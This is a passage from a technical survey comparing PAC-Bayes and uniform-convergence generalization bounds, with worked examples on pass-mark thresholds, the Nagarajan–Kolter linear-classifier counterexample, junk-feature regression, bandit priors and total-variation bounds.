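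Using this knowledge only to choose the prior is not enough. The theorem already allows the prior to depend on the distribution, but the algorithm is fixed before the distribution is chosen. Without information about which grades are common, an algorithm may output a threshold that is far more precise than necessary, and no prior can assign high probability to the extra digits.

For the same reason, Livni and Moran could not use the most common kind of impossibility proof, which finds one distribution that is hard for every algorithm. The student-number example works this way because no algorithm can predict the random labels of students outside the sample. For thresholds, each distribution is easy for some algorithm, so the proof has to construct a hard distribution for each algorithm.

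### A prior that sees a shuffled double sample

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, remove the difficulty by using the ghost sample from the VC proof. They pair each of the n real examples with a ghost example from the same distribution. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair is real.

For a fixed hypothesis and fixed pairs, shuffling each pair with a fair coin makes its contribution to the difference L̂′(h) − L̂(h) equally likely to be positive or negative. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the average of exp(λ(L̂′(h) − L̂(h))) to exp(λ²/(2n)). Because the prior is the same whichever members are real, the proof can exchange the averages over hypotheses and over shuffles, as in the standard PAC-Bayes proof. In its simplest form, the result is that for λ fixed in advance, with probability at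 least 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(2n) + ( E_ghost[ KL(Q‖P) ] + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

where the expectation is over the ghost sample.

Suppose the learner sets the pass mark at the lowest passing grade in its sample. That grade is one of the 2n grades in the double sample. If the prior gives equal weight to these 2n marks and to one more mark above them all, in case nobody in the sample passes, the divergence is at most ln(2n + 1), which is 9.9 nats for 10,000 examples. The learner does not have to randomize, and with the best λ the width at δ = 0.05 is 0.051 on any scale of grades, compared with 0.11 for the standard VC bound.

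For a class of VC dimension d, the divergence is at most d ln(2n) if the learner minimizes training error in a suitably consistent way, which requires its chosen hypothesis to be on a list that can be written down from the pairs alone. Grünwald and colleagues prove that every class with finite VC dimension has such a learner. They also cover learners whose output can be reconstructed from only k of the training examples. There are at most (2n)^k ways to choose k examples in order from the double sample, so the divergence for these learners is at most k ln(2n). The pass-mark learner is nearly of this kind, with k = 1.

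The drawback is that the divergence now depends on unobserved ghost examples, so the analyst has to bound it for every ghost sample, for example by d ln(2n). With that bound, the method recovers VC-type rates.

A PAC-Bayes bound can also improve on the usual square-root rate. The excess loss of a hypothesis on an example is its loss minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. If the average squared excess loss is at most a constant times the average excess loss, the excess risk of a learner that minimizes training error shrinks like the divergence divided by n, even when its training error is not zero. This condition holds for bounded squared error, and for the zero-one loss when noise flips every label with the same probability.

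*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) gives a related approach for learners whose divergence is infinite under every prior. It considers a learner that estimates the mean of a Gaussian by averaging its examples. The loss is the squared distance to a new example, capped at 1. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous because the output is a single point on a continuous scale. The paper divides the sample into blocks and considers how the output varies when one block stays fixed and the others are redrawn. The redrawn examples make the output random, so its divergence from a suitable prior is finite. For 10,000 examples and blocks of one example, the resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.0035.

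This calculation requires some knowledge of the data distribution, and it bounds only the average gap over samples. Frey and colleagues prove that a high-probability version with the usual dependence on ln(1/δ) is impossible in general. In their counterexample, the learner overfits badly on rare samples and has zero loss on all others. Those rare samples barely affect the average gap, but a high-probability bound has to allow for them.

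### A linear classifier that defeats two-sided uniform bounds

Thresholds are easy for uniform bounds because the class is so limited. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that for a larger class, a uniform bound can fail to be useful even after the analyst leaves out every hypothesis that the learner would never choose.

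In an initial experiment on MNIST, the networks' test error fell roughly like n^−0.43 as the training set size n grew, but two published bounds increased at least as fast as n^0.68. Both bounds include measures of the size of the weights, which also grew with n. The experiment used a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked what the smallest possible uniform bound would be for a given algorithm and distribution. The analyst may discard a set of samples with a total probability of at most δ. The class contains only the hypotheses that the algorithm produces from the remaining samples. The bound is the largest absolute difference between risk and training error, over all hypotheses in this class and all remaining samples. No other choice of class can give a smaller two-sided uniform bound for this algorithm.

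The main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal features and a very large number D of noise features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signal features equal 2y times a fixed vector u of length 1/√n. The noise features are independent Gaussians whose variances add up to 32. The learner's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The learner predicts +1 for a new input if the weighted sum of its features is positive.

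The signal features contribute 4y to the score of every input. For a new input, the noise features contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). With 1,024 noise features per training example, the standard deviation is 1, so the classifier errs only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which happens on about 0.003% of new inputs. For a training input, the noise features add about 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. The total score is then about 36y, so the classifier gets every training example right.

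If we reverse the sign of all the noise features in the training set, the copied noise contributes about −32y, the total score becomes about −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is just as likely as the original, because reversing the sign of a Gaussian centred on zero does not change its distribution.

If δ is at most 1/4, the analyst cannot discard enough samples to avoid this problem. The probability that a sample or its reversal has been discarded is at most 2δ, which is no more than 1/2, so some sample remains together with its reversal. The classifier trained on that sample has a risk of 0.003% but an error rate of 100% on the reversed sample, so the smallest two-sided bound is almost 1. Each classifier fails on a very unlikely sample, but that sample differs between classifiers, and the analyst must discard the same set for all of them. Nagarajan and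 Kolter note that the argument also applies to bounds with a different width for each hypothesis.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. The inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units and learned from up to 65,000 examples. Its test error fell as the sample grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that large networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points.

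### PAC-Bayes bounds in the same example

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds also have this problem once the analyst converts them into guarantees for a deterministic classifier, even though these bounds usually limit only how far the risk exceeds the training error. The divergence kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is large whenever the training error and the risk are far apart, whichever is higher, so a PAC-Bayes theorem that limits this divergence also rules out a training error far above the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the resulting guarantee for the deterministic classifier is also nearly vacuous in their examples.

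Randomizing the predictor does not solve the problem if P and Q are ordinary Gaussians. Suppose P is centred on zero and Q on the learned weights, both with standard deviation σ for every weight. The squared length of the weight vector is about 36n, so the divergence is about 18n/σ². The square-root form is vacuous unless σ is greater than 3. But at σ = 3, the randomness in the weights changes each score by about 17 in a typical draw, while the signal contributes 4. The randomized classifier would err on about 41% of new inputs.

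### One-sided bounds

A reversed sample gives a good classifier a high training error. This is harmless because the only dangerous mistake is to believe that a bad classifier is good, and ruling that out requires only an upper bound on L(h) − L̂(h). In the linear example, every classifier that the learner is likely to produce has a risk close to zero. Training error cannot be negative, so L(h) − L̂(h) is never much above zero for these classifiers, whatever the sample.

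*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) points out that a similar limit holds for every learner whose risk approaches the lowest possible value. A one-sided uniform bound holds automatically if the analyst chooses the class of all hypotheses with nearly optimal risk, so no counterexample like Nagarajan and Kolter's can exist for one-sided bounds. But this defence is circular as an explanation, because the analyst must know that the risk is low before choosing the class. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only two-sided bounds, and reply that existing proof techniques control both directions and are not simple to make purely one-sided.

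Ebtekar and colleagues partly disagree about how much this matters. They note that with Rademacher complexity, bounding both directions loosens the bound by only a small constant factor, but some other methods give much tighter bounds in the direction that learning requires.

### Regression with junk features

Zhou and colleagues examined the question in a regression problem where the learner fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. The loss is squared error, so it can exceed 1. A few signal features determine the label, apart from random noise with variance v, so no predictor can have risk below v. The inputs also have a vast number of junk features, which are unrelated to the label and whose variances add up to T. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly.

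The junk features absorb the noise in the training labels. They hardly affect predictions for a new input, because its junk features are nearly uncorrelated with those of the training inputs. As long as T grows more slowly than n, the learner's risk approaches v, the best possible value.

A natural class for a uniform bound is the set of all weight vectors no longer than the learned one. The learned vector's squared length is about vn/T, or 100v for n = 10,000 and T = 100. Sample estimates of the features' variances and correlations are off by an amount of order √(T/n), which is 0.1 here. Some vector in the class has a gap of about the product of these two quantities, 10v, while the learned vector's gap is only about v. Since the product grows like √(n/T), the uniform bound gets worse with more data.

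Two-sided bounds also fail for every other choice of class. The argument again reverses features, this time the junk ones. In the simplest case, there are no signal features and the labels are pure noise with variance v. A predictor trained on the reversed sample predicts −y for every original example with label y, so its squared error on the original sample averages 4v. Its risk is close to v, so the two differ by about 3v. To show that the learner is nearly optimal, a bound on the gap would have to approach v.

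Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided bound for the class of short weight vectors to fail too, but did not prove it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that it does for any problem with at least one signal feature. Their proof uses a direction that combines a signal feature with junk features that happen to offset it in the sample. If the weights are wrong along this direction, the errors partly cancel on the training data but not on new data, so their effect is smaller in the sample. For n = 10,000 and T = 100, the difference is about 0.095 for each unit of squared length, so the one-sided gap is about 9.5v, almost as large as the two-sided one.

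The failure therefore also occurs with one-sided bounds. This result applies to one natural class, whereas the argument for two-sided bounds covers every class.

Zhou and colleagues found a kind of uniform bound that does work here. It covers only weight vectors that are short and fit the training data exactly, because neither property alone is enough for a low risk. If the limit on length is α times the length of the shortest vector that fits the data, the largest risk among the vectors covered approaches α²v. A learner that fits the data with a vector 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk of at most about 1.21v.

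Like the classical bound for zero training error, this bound depends on the sample, because the sample determines which hypotheses have zero training error. A general bound that narrows as the training error falls could also imply the result, but only with a leading constant of 1. The best general version that Zhou and colleagues cite has a factor of 200,000 ln³ n.

### Bounding a nearby predictor

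Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a different predictor. Let ĥ be the learned hypothesis and Q a surrogate, which may be randomized. The expected gap of ĥ is the expected value of

[ L(ĥ) − L(Q) ] + [ L(Q) − L̂(Q) ] + [ L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ) ]

A uniform bound limits only the middle term, so the analyst needs a separate argument about how the two predictors differ to limit the other two terms.

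In one of their examples, each input is a string of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input, and it gets even those right if they are also in the training set. With 10,000 training examples, its risk is at most 10,000/2^40, or about one in 100 million. But it gets almost everything wrong on a sample made of these flipped inputs with their true labels. Such a sample is as likely as the original, so the two-sided uniform bound is close to 1.

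Negrea and colleagues construct the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random and training the classifier again. The new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so the expected risk does not change. But the surrogate rarely errs on the opposite of any particular original input, because the redrawn bits would have to match the original ones. For 10,000 examples, their limit on the expected gap is about 0.07 if k = 20 and 0.00005 if k = 30.

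For regression, Negrea and colleagues use the predictor that the same learner would produce from noiseless training labels. This predictor's training error is about v instead of zero, but it belongs to a class with a small two-sided uniform bound. They combine this bound with a separate limit on the effect of the noise to recover the result that the risk approaches v. Their original theorem had an error, and the corrected version needs the same conditions on the features as an earlier proof by Bartlett and colleagues that did not use uniform convergence.

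The method also works for the linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter. Setting the weights on the noise features to zero gives a surrogate with few parameters and a small uniform bound. The score calculation shows that removing these weights changes the prediction on only 0.003% of new inputs. But that calculation requires detailed knowledge of the data distribution, so the method explains why the classifier generalizes but cannot certify from data alone that it does.

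The surrogate also has to retain some information about the sample. If it ignores the data, its gap is tiny, but bounding the other two terms is then as hard as the original problem.

### What the two sets of counterexamples jointly imply

The two impossibility results differ in scope. Livni and Moran show that, for a fixed class, every algorithm has some bad distribution, though that distribution may never occur in practice. Nagarajan and Kolter show that, for a fixed algorithm and distribution, no class gives a useful two-sided bound. The learner predicts well in both cases, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a predictor generalizes badly.

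The learned predictors in these examples also contain information about the sample that barely affects their risk. For thresholds, this is the exact position of the mark, and for the linear classifier, it is the copied noise. This information increases the KL divergence because a prior fixed in advance cannot match it. It also enlarges the set of hypotheses that a uniform bound has to cover, and each of them can fail on a different sample. The double-sample prior reduces the KL divergence by including only the thresholds that 2n examples could produce, and the surrogates discard the extra information.

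Each kind of bound fails on some problems where the other is useful. The VC bound is useful for learning thresholds on an unlimited scale, where the standard PAC-Bayes bound fails. For decision trees of unlimited depth, every uniform bound fails, but the Occam bound, which is essentially a special case of PAC-Bayes, is still useful for shallow trees.

Some problems call for neither. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for binary classification, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds, but that this equivalence breaks down elsewhere, for instance when there are many possible labels. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove optimal bounds for several such problems by counting leave-one-out errors, the mistakes a learner makes when it trains on all examples but one and predicts the label of the remaining one. Suppose that the order of the examples does not affect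 the learner, and that it makes at most M of these errors in total on any sample that some hypothesis fits perfectly. If the learner trains on the first t examples, for each t from n/4 to n − 1, the average risk of the resulting predictors is at most

4.82 ( M + ln(2/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For binary classes of VC dimension d, some learner achieves M = d. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7%, and the proof uses neither a prior nor a bound that holds for the whole class.

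## When a uniform bound is the better choice

For many problems, both kinds of bound are valid and non-vacuous, so the choice depends on which is tighter and which is easier to use. We can compare them directly because a uniform bound limits the gap of every hypothesis, and so the average gap under any posterior Q.

### The crossover for a finite class

A fair comparison uses the same concentration inequality on both sides. In their square-root forms, the union bound and the standard PAC-Bayes bound have widths of

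√( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )  and  √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter exactly when

KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n) < ln|H|

The kl forms give the same condition, since they have the same two numerators.

For |H| = 2^20 and n = 10,000, ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(2√n) is 5.3, so the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the uniform bound only if the divergence is below 8.6 nats. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the condition becomes P(h) > 2√n/|H|. The prior must then give h a weight of more than about 1/5,200, which is 200 times its weight under a uniform prior. Even then, the Occam bound with the same weights is tighter because it has no ln(2√n) term, so an informed prior is a reason to use the Occam bound for a single hypothesis from a finite class.

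Under a uniform prior, KL(Q‖P) equals ln|H| minus the entropy of Q, which is the average of ln(1/Q(h)) under Q. The ln|H| terms in the two bounds cancel, so the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter only when the entropy exceeds ln(2√n). If Q is spread evenly over k hypotheses, its entropy is ln k, so the threshold is the earlier 2√n = 200 hypotheses, however large the class is. An uneven Q must cover more. If half of its weight is on one hypothesis, the other half must be spread over more than 10,000 others.

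At best, when Q equals P, PAC-Bayes only reduces the width from the union bound's 0.029 to 0.020. With a class of 2^320 hypotheses, the union bound has a width of 0.11, so PAC-Bayes could reduce it much more.

### Equal weights when no prior is defensible

A uniform bound is the better choice when the analyst has no reason to favour any hypothesis. The Occam bound adds a penalty of ln(1/P(h)) for hypothesis h. The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/|H| and the largest penalty is at least ln|H|. The largest penalty equals ln|H| only if every weight is 1/|H|. Any other weights make the Occam bound wider than the union bound for at least one hypothesis, which may be the one selected using the data.

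Equal weights also give the lowest average penalty if the data are equally likely to select any hypothesis. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ln(1/P(h)) over the class is at least ln|H|. Guan and colleagues used a uniform prior for their 50 randomly drawn classifiers because they had no prior information about the data. An analyst without such information should expect a bound no tighter than the uniform one.

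A weak hunch is enough to change this. In the earlier example, 32 favoured rules shared half of δ. If the selected rule is one of them, the penalty falls by 9.7 nats, and otherwise it rises by 0.7. So the unequal weights lower the expected penalty if the probability of selecting one of the 32 is more than about 1 in 15.

### Small classes, simple classes and small samples

The divergence cannot be negative, so the crossover condition fails for every prior and posterior when |H| is at most 2√n. With 10,000 examples, that means any class of up to 200 hypotheses. If the university records whole-number grades, it has 102 possible pass marks and a union bound of 0.0195, while the standard PAC-Bayes width is at least 0.0204. The union bound is also smaller when someone picks the best of 20 trained models on a validation set of that size.

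For an infinite class with a low VC dimension, the uniform bound needs more data to become useful. With a million students, the standard VC bound limits the gap to 0.013 for every pass mark, on any scale of grades, whereas the standard PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous for some distributions of grades. For a class of VC dimension 10, the limit at a million examples is 0.033. A sharper bound could lower it by at most 3.3 percentage points, which matters only if a decision depends on the difference.

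Simple bounds can also be the better choice when data are scarce. Catoni warns that the most sophisticated PAC-Bayes bounds are more efficient only for large samples, because their longer proofs lead to looser constants. A sample is small if it has few examples relative to the number of parameters, so a large collection of images can still be a small sample for a complex model. Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, then check whether the others improve on them. For small samples, Catoni tightens Vapnik-type bounds, for instance by letting the ghost sample be larger than the real one.

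Uniform bounds are vacuous for large neural networks, and a test set is usually the best option for them. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

### Fixed predictors and later choices

A bank that publishes a credit-scoring formula with fixed weights cannot draw new weights for each applicant. If the prior is continuous, the PAC-Bayes bound for that formula is infinite, while a VC bound applies to it directly. All the methods for removing the randomness from a PAC-Bayes predictor add a term to the bound or restrict the model.

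The randomized version may behave almost identically to the fixed one. For rules that compare each of h measurements with its own threshold, Catoni's randomization keeps each threshold in the interval between its two neighbouring training values. If the thresholds are fixed in advance and there are n training examples, a new example falls in one of these intervals with probability at most 2h/(n + 1), which is 0.06% for three measurements and 10,000 examples. But Catoni calls this result only indicative, because a learner chooses its thresholds from the data. The formal guarantee still covers only the randomized rule.

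A uniform bound is also convenient when people may overrule the algorithm. Suppose the learner recommends a pass mark of 58, but a committee prefers 60 because it is easier to explain. The uniform bound has the same width, 0.0195, for both marks. The PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds also cover the committee's choice, but their width depends on the weight the analyst gave to 60 beforehand. If that weight was low, 60 gets a worse guarantee than an equally accurate mark with a higher weight, which may be hard to justify to the committee.

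Equal widths also make candidates easy to compare. Covering gaps in both directions raises the width for the 102 pass marks to 0.0204. If the training errors of two marks differ by more than twice this width, or 4.1 percentage points, the mark with the lower training error also has the lower risk. This holds for all pairs of marks at once, with 95% confidence.

### Setting a sample size in advance

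A hospital that pays specialists to label scans has to decide how many to pay for before it sees the results. The uniform bound answers this question directly. Solving the union bound for n shows that a width of at most w requires

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / (2w²)

For w = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a single rule fixed in advance needs 600 scans, and a choice among 2^20 rules needs 3,372. Zhao, who states the theorem as a minimum sample size, attributes the ln|H| term to searching over the class. At this width, each doubling of the class adds only 139 scans. Reducing the width to 0.01 requires 25 times as many scans, or about 84,000 for the 2^20 rules.

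A hospital may instead want the selected rule to be nearly as good as the best one in the class. For an excess risk of at most 0.05, every rule's error on the sample has to be within 0.025 of its true risk, which takes about 14,000 scans. If the hospital knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, 338 scans are enough to keep the risk below 0.05 for any rule that fits them perfectly. Zhao points out that this takes much less data because it only requires ruling out that a bad rule makes no mistakes on the sample, rather than estimating every rule's risk.

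The choice of uniform bound greatly affects how many examples to plan for. For linear rules with ten parameters and a width of 0.05, the standard VC bound requires about 408,000 examples. If the analyst commits to storing each parameter in 8 bits, the union bound requires 11,690.

Underestimating the divergence can make a PAC-Bayes bound much wider than planned. An analyst who expects a divergence of 100 nats needs about 21,700 examples for a width of 0.05. If the divergence turns out to be 1,000 nats, the width at that sample size is 0.15.

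Guarantees fixed in advance are also common in reinforcement learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* defines them by the number of episodes needed for a policy to be within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. It motivates them with clinical trials, which cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the required number of episodes grows with the number of states times the number of actions times the cube of the episode length, divided by ε², so doubling the episode length requires about eight times as many episodes. The survey also recommends computing certificates during learning and deploying the policy only once a certificate is below the required tolerance.

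### When nobody can compute the average over Q

A uniform bound requires only the training error of the chosen hypothesis. A PAC-Bayes bound requires L̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and for some posteriors neither is easy to compute.

Catoni considers rules that compare h measurements with thresholds and then look up a label in a table. For these rules, the number of operations needed to compute the Gibbs posterior is proportional to (n + 1)^h × 2^h times the number of labels. With n = 10,000 examples and two labels, this is about 40,000 for one measurement and 16 trillion for three. Exact calculation is therefore possible only for small problems, and larger ones need random sampling.

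Estimating L̂(Q) by sampling adds its own error. If the analyst can draw independent hypotheses from Q and test each one on the whole training set, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 92,000 draws to keep this error below 0.005 with 99% confidence. Fewer are enough if the error rate is low. If the analyst can only approximate Q, for example with a simulation that may not have run long enough, the draws come from a different distribution whose divergence from P is unknown.

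### Learned priors in bandit problems

An experiment on decision problems shows how little a better prior can help when the class is small. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner has to find which of several actions has the highest average reward. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compared ways to choose the prior when the learner works from past records. The benchmark had ten actions and 1,000 records of randomly chosen actions. Each reward was 0 or 1, and the best action had an average reward of 0.8.

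Flynn and colleagues compared a uniform prior with six alternatives that used the data or the unknown reward distribution, including a prior trained on part of the records, a differentially private prior and several versions of the Gibbs distribution. None gave a higher reward or a higher guaranteed reward than the uniform prior. Two of the methods had a setting that controlled how strongly the data influenced the prior, and both gave their best guarantee when it was zero, which makes the prior uniform. Two methods gave vacuous guarantees, with average lower limits of −3.6 and −5.6 on a reward that cannot be negative.

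Flynn and colleagues explain that the divergence from a uniform prior over ten actions is at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, so a better prior could do little to tighten the bound. The rest of the numerator, ln(2√n/δ), is 7.1 nats at δ = 0.05. Training a prior on part of the records also leaves fewer records for computing the bound.

We can check this with the kl form. The learner's estimate for an action uses only the records in which that action was chosen, and multiplies those rewards by ten to make up for the missing records. Suppose the estimate for the best action is 0.8.

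| Bound for the best action | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, uniform prior | 0.48 |
| PAC-Bayes, perfect prior at no cost | 0.52 |
| PAC-Bayes, perfect prior trained on half the records | 0.43 |
| Union bound over the ten actions | 0.55 |

Even a perfect prior would not make up for losing half of the data. The union bound is tighter than all three PAC-Bayes bounds because ten actions are far fewer than 2√n = 63. The experiment did not include the union bound among its seven methods.

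The result changed in a second benchmark with a large policy class. The best action depended on ten numbers describing the situation, and each policy had 100 adjustable weights. In this setting, the divergence from the prior has no upper limit. With 10,000 records, a prior trained on part of the data gave a higher reward and a higher guarantee than a standard Gaussian prior. The differentially private prior still did not help, because its penalty cancelled the benefit as soon as the prior became informative.

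Flynn and colleagues also trained neural-network policies, using half of the records for the prior. On a handwritten-digit recognition task, the expected reward was 0.94 and the guarantee was 0.91. They expected an existing uniform bound to be vacuous for these networks, so they compared their method with test-set bounds instead. The PAC-Bayes guarantees were higher in nearly every case.

### Using both kinds of bound

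An analyst who is unsure about a prior can mix it with a uniform one. Let P₁ be the informed prior, and give each hypothesis the weight

P(h) = ½ P₁(h) + ½ × 1/|H|

An equal mixture of the uniform and informed priors gives h at least half the weight that either prior alone would, so the penalty ln(1/P(h)) exceeds the smaller of their two penalties by at most ln 2. For 2^20 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the Occam bound is never wider than 0.0296, compared with 0.0290 for the union bound, and it can be much narrower if the informed prior is good. If the uniform prior gets 90% of the mixture instead, the penalty is at most about 0.1 nats larger than with the uniform prior alone and about 2.3 nats larger than with the informed prior alone.

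The same argument works for any list of priors, and for KL(Q‖P) as well as for single hypotheses. Flynn and colleagues note that mixing the priors with weights pᵢ gives the same bound as a union bound that assigns prior i a failure probability of pᵢδ.

An analyst can also compute both a uniform bound and a PAC-Bayes bound and report the smaller limit. Each needs a failure probability of δ/2, so that both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds ln 2 to each numerator. A hospital could plan its sample size with the uniform bound at δ/2 and later report the PAC-Bayes bound if it turns out to be tighter. Computing both at the full δ and keeping the smaller limit would not be valid, because the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 2δ.

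For a finite class, one PAC-Bayes bound avoids the crossover entirely. It is Catoni's bound based on Hoeffding's lemma, with a uniform prior and

λ = √( 8n (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) )

This λ depends only on quantities known in advance. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the terms λ/(8n) and (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/λ are equal, and their sum equals the width of the union bound. For any other Q, the divergence is smaller, so the bound is narrower. When Q is spread evenly over 1,000 of the 2^20 hypotheses, the bound's width is 0.023, compared with 0.028 for the square-root form and 0.029 for the union bound.

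Fixing λ in advance may do little harm in other settings too. In their bandit experiments, Flynn and colleagues found that a fixed λ gave better results than choosing λ with part of the data or from a list, because the bound barely changed near the best value of λ. But the advantage over the union bound disappears when the training error is low. At a training error of 3%, the kl form of the union bound has a width of only 0.011.

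Seldin describes a similar compromise for an infinite class, which is to divide it into subclasses, give each a share of δ, and use a VC bound within each. If subclass k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), the shares add up to 1. If the tenth subclass has VC dimension 10, splitting δ this way raises its VC width at 10,000 examples only from 0.269 to 0.276. Seldin considers the method much less flexible than PAC-Bayes, because all the rules in a subclass still have the same width.

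A PAC-Bayes argument can also produce a uniform bound. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start from a network whose weights implement a known algorithm for recognizing textures, and fine-tune it while keeping the weights within a distance R of their starting values. Their bound covers every network within that distance, under a condition on how sharply the outputs change with the weights. The bound's width is proportional to R and shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples. The starting network serves as the prior, but the guarantee applies to ordinary networks with fixed weights.

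### Bounds that fall back on the uniform one

*Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) builds the uniform bound into the PAC-Bayes theorem. It replaces the KL divergence with the total variation distance TV(Q, P), the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of hypotheses. This distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and never exceeds 1.

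The proof uses a simple fact. If a function takes values between 0 and M, its averages under Q and P differ by at most M × TV(Q, P). Amit and colleagues apply this to the squared generalization gap, multiplied by 2(n − 1). A uniform bound u supplies the maximum M, since it limits the size of every gap. The usual PAC-Bayes argument limits the average under P. The result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

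L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √( u² TV(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ) / (2(n − 1)) )

where u is a two-sided uniform bound computed at δ/2.

For a class with VC dimension 10 and 10,000 examples, the VC bound u is 0.270. The new bound's width is 0.271 when the total variation distance (TV) between Q and P is 1, 0.19 when TV is 0.5, and 0.025 when Q equals P. The new bound is therefore never much worse than the VC bound, even when Q is concentrated on a single hypothesis and the prior P is continuous, which makes the KL divergence infinite. For the same reason, it gives a useful guarantee for thresholds.

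The second term matters more when the uniform bound is already tight. For the class of 2^20 hypotheses, the total-variation bound has a width of 0.039 when TV = 1, compared with 0.029 for the union bound. The total-variation bound is tighter only if TV is below about 0.22.

Total variation also approaches its maximum quickly as the learner narrows its choice. If Q keeps only the best 1% of the prior P's weight, the total variation distance is 0.99 and the bound is almost the same as the uniform one. The KL divergence is only 4.6 nats, which gives the KL bound a width of 0.025. The total-variation bound helps most when Q stays close to P but puts a little weight where P has almost none.

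A second version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn P into Q. Two different point masses always have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distance is small if the two hypotheses are close. However, this version requires the generalization gap to change smoothly with the parameters.

Amit and colleagues tested the Wasserstein version on a simulated regression problem with ten parameters, a loss between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The table gives the upper bounds on the risk with 400 examples. The learned predictor's actual risk was about 0.021.

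| Spread of the weights | Uniform bound | Wasserstein bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.01, posterior 0.001 | 3.32 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Prior 0.0001, posterior 0.001 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Both zero (fixed predictors) | 3.32 | 0.18 | Undefined |

The Wasserstein bound was tighter than the uniform bound in all three cases, and tighter than the KL bound when the prior was too narrow. But the problem required almost no learning. The inputs contributed at most 0.01 to each label, while the noise ranged up to 0.5, so a predictor that always outputs zero (the centre of the prior) is close to optimal. With 400 examples, Hoeffding's inequality for that predictor alone gives a bound of about 0.08, which is lower than any figure in the table.

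Both new bounds depend on a uniform bound, so they are of little use for large networks. In the earlier example of a million-weight network, the union bound had a width of 13.6, and the total-variation bound would be vacuous unless TV were below about 0.005. Amit and colleagues leave open whether high-probability bounds of this kind require a uniform bound for the whole class. They suggest that a uniform bound covering only the hypotheses with low training error might be enough.
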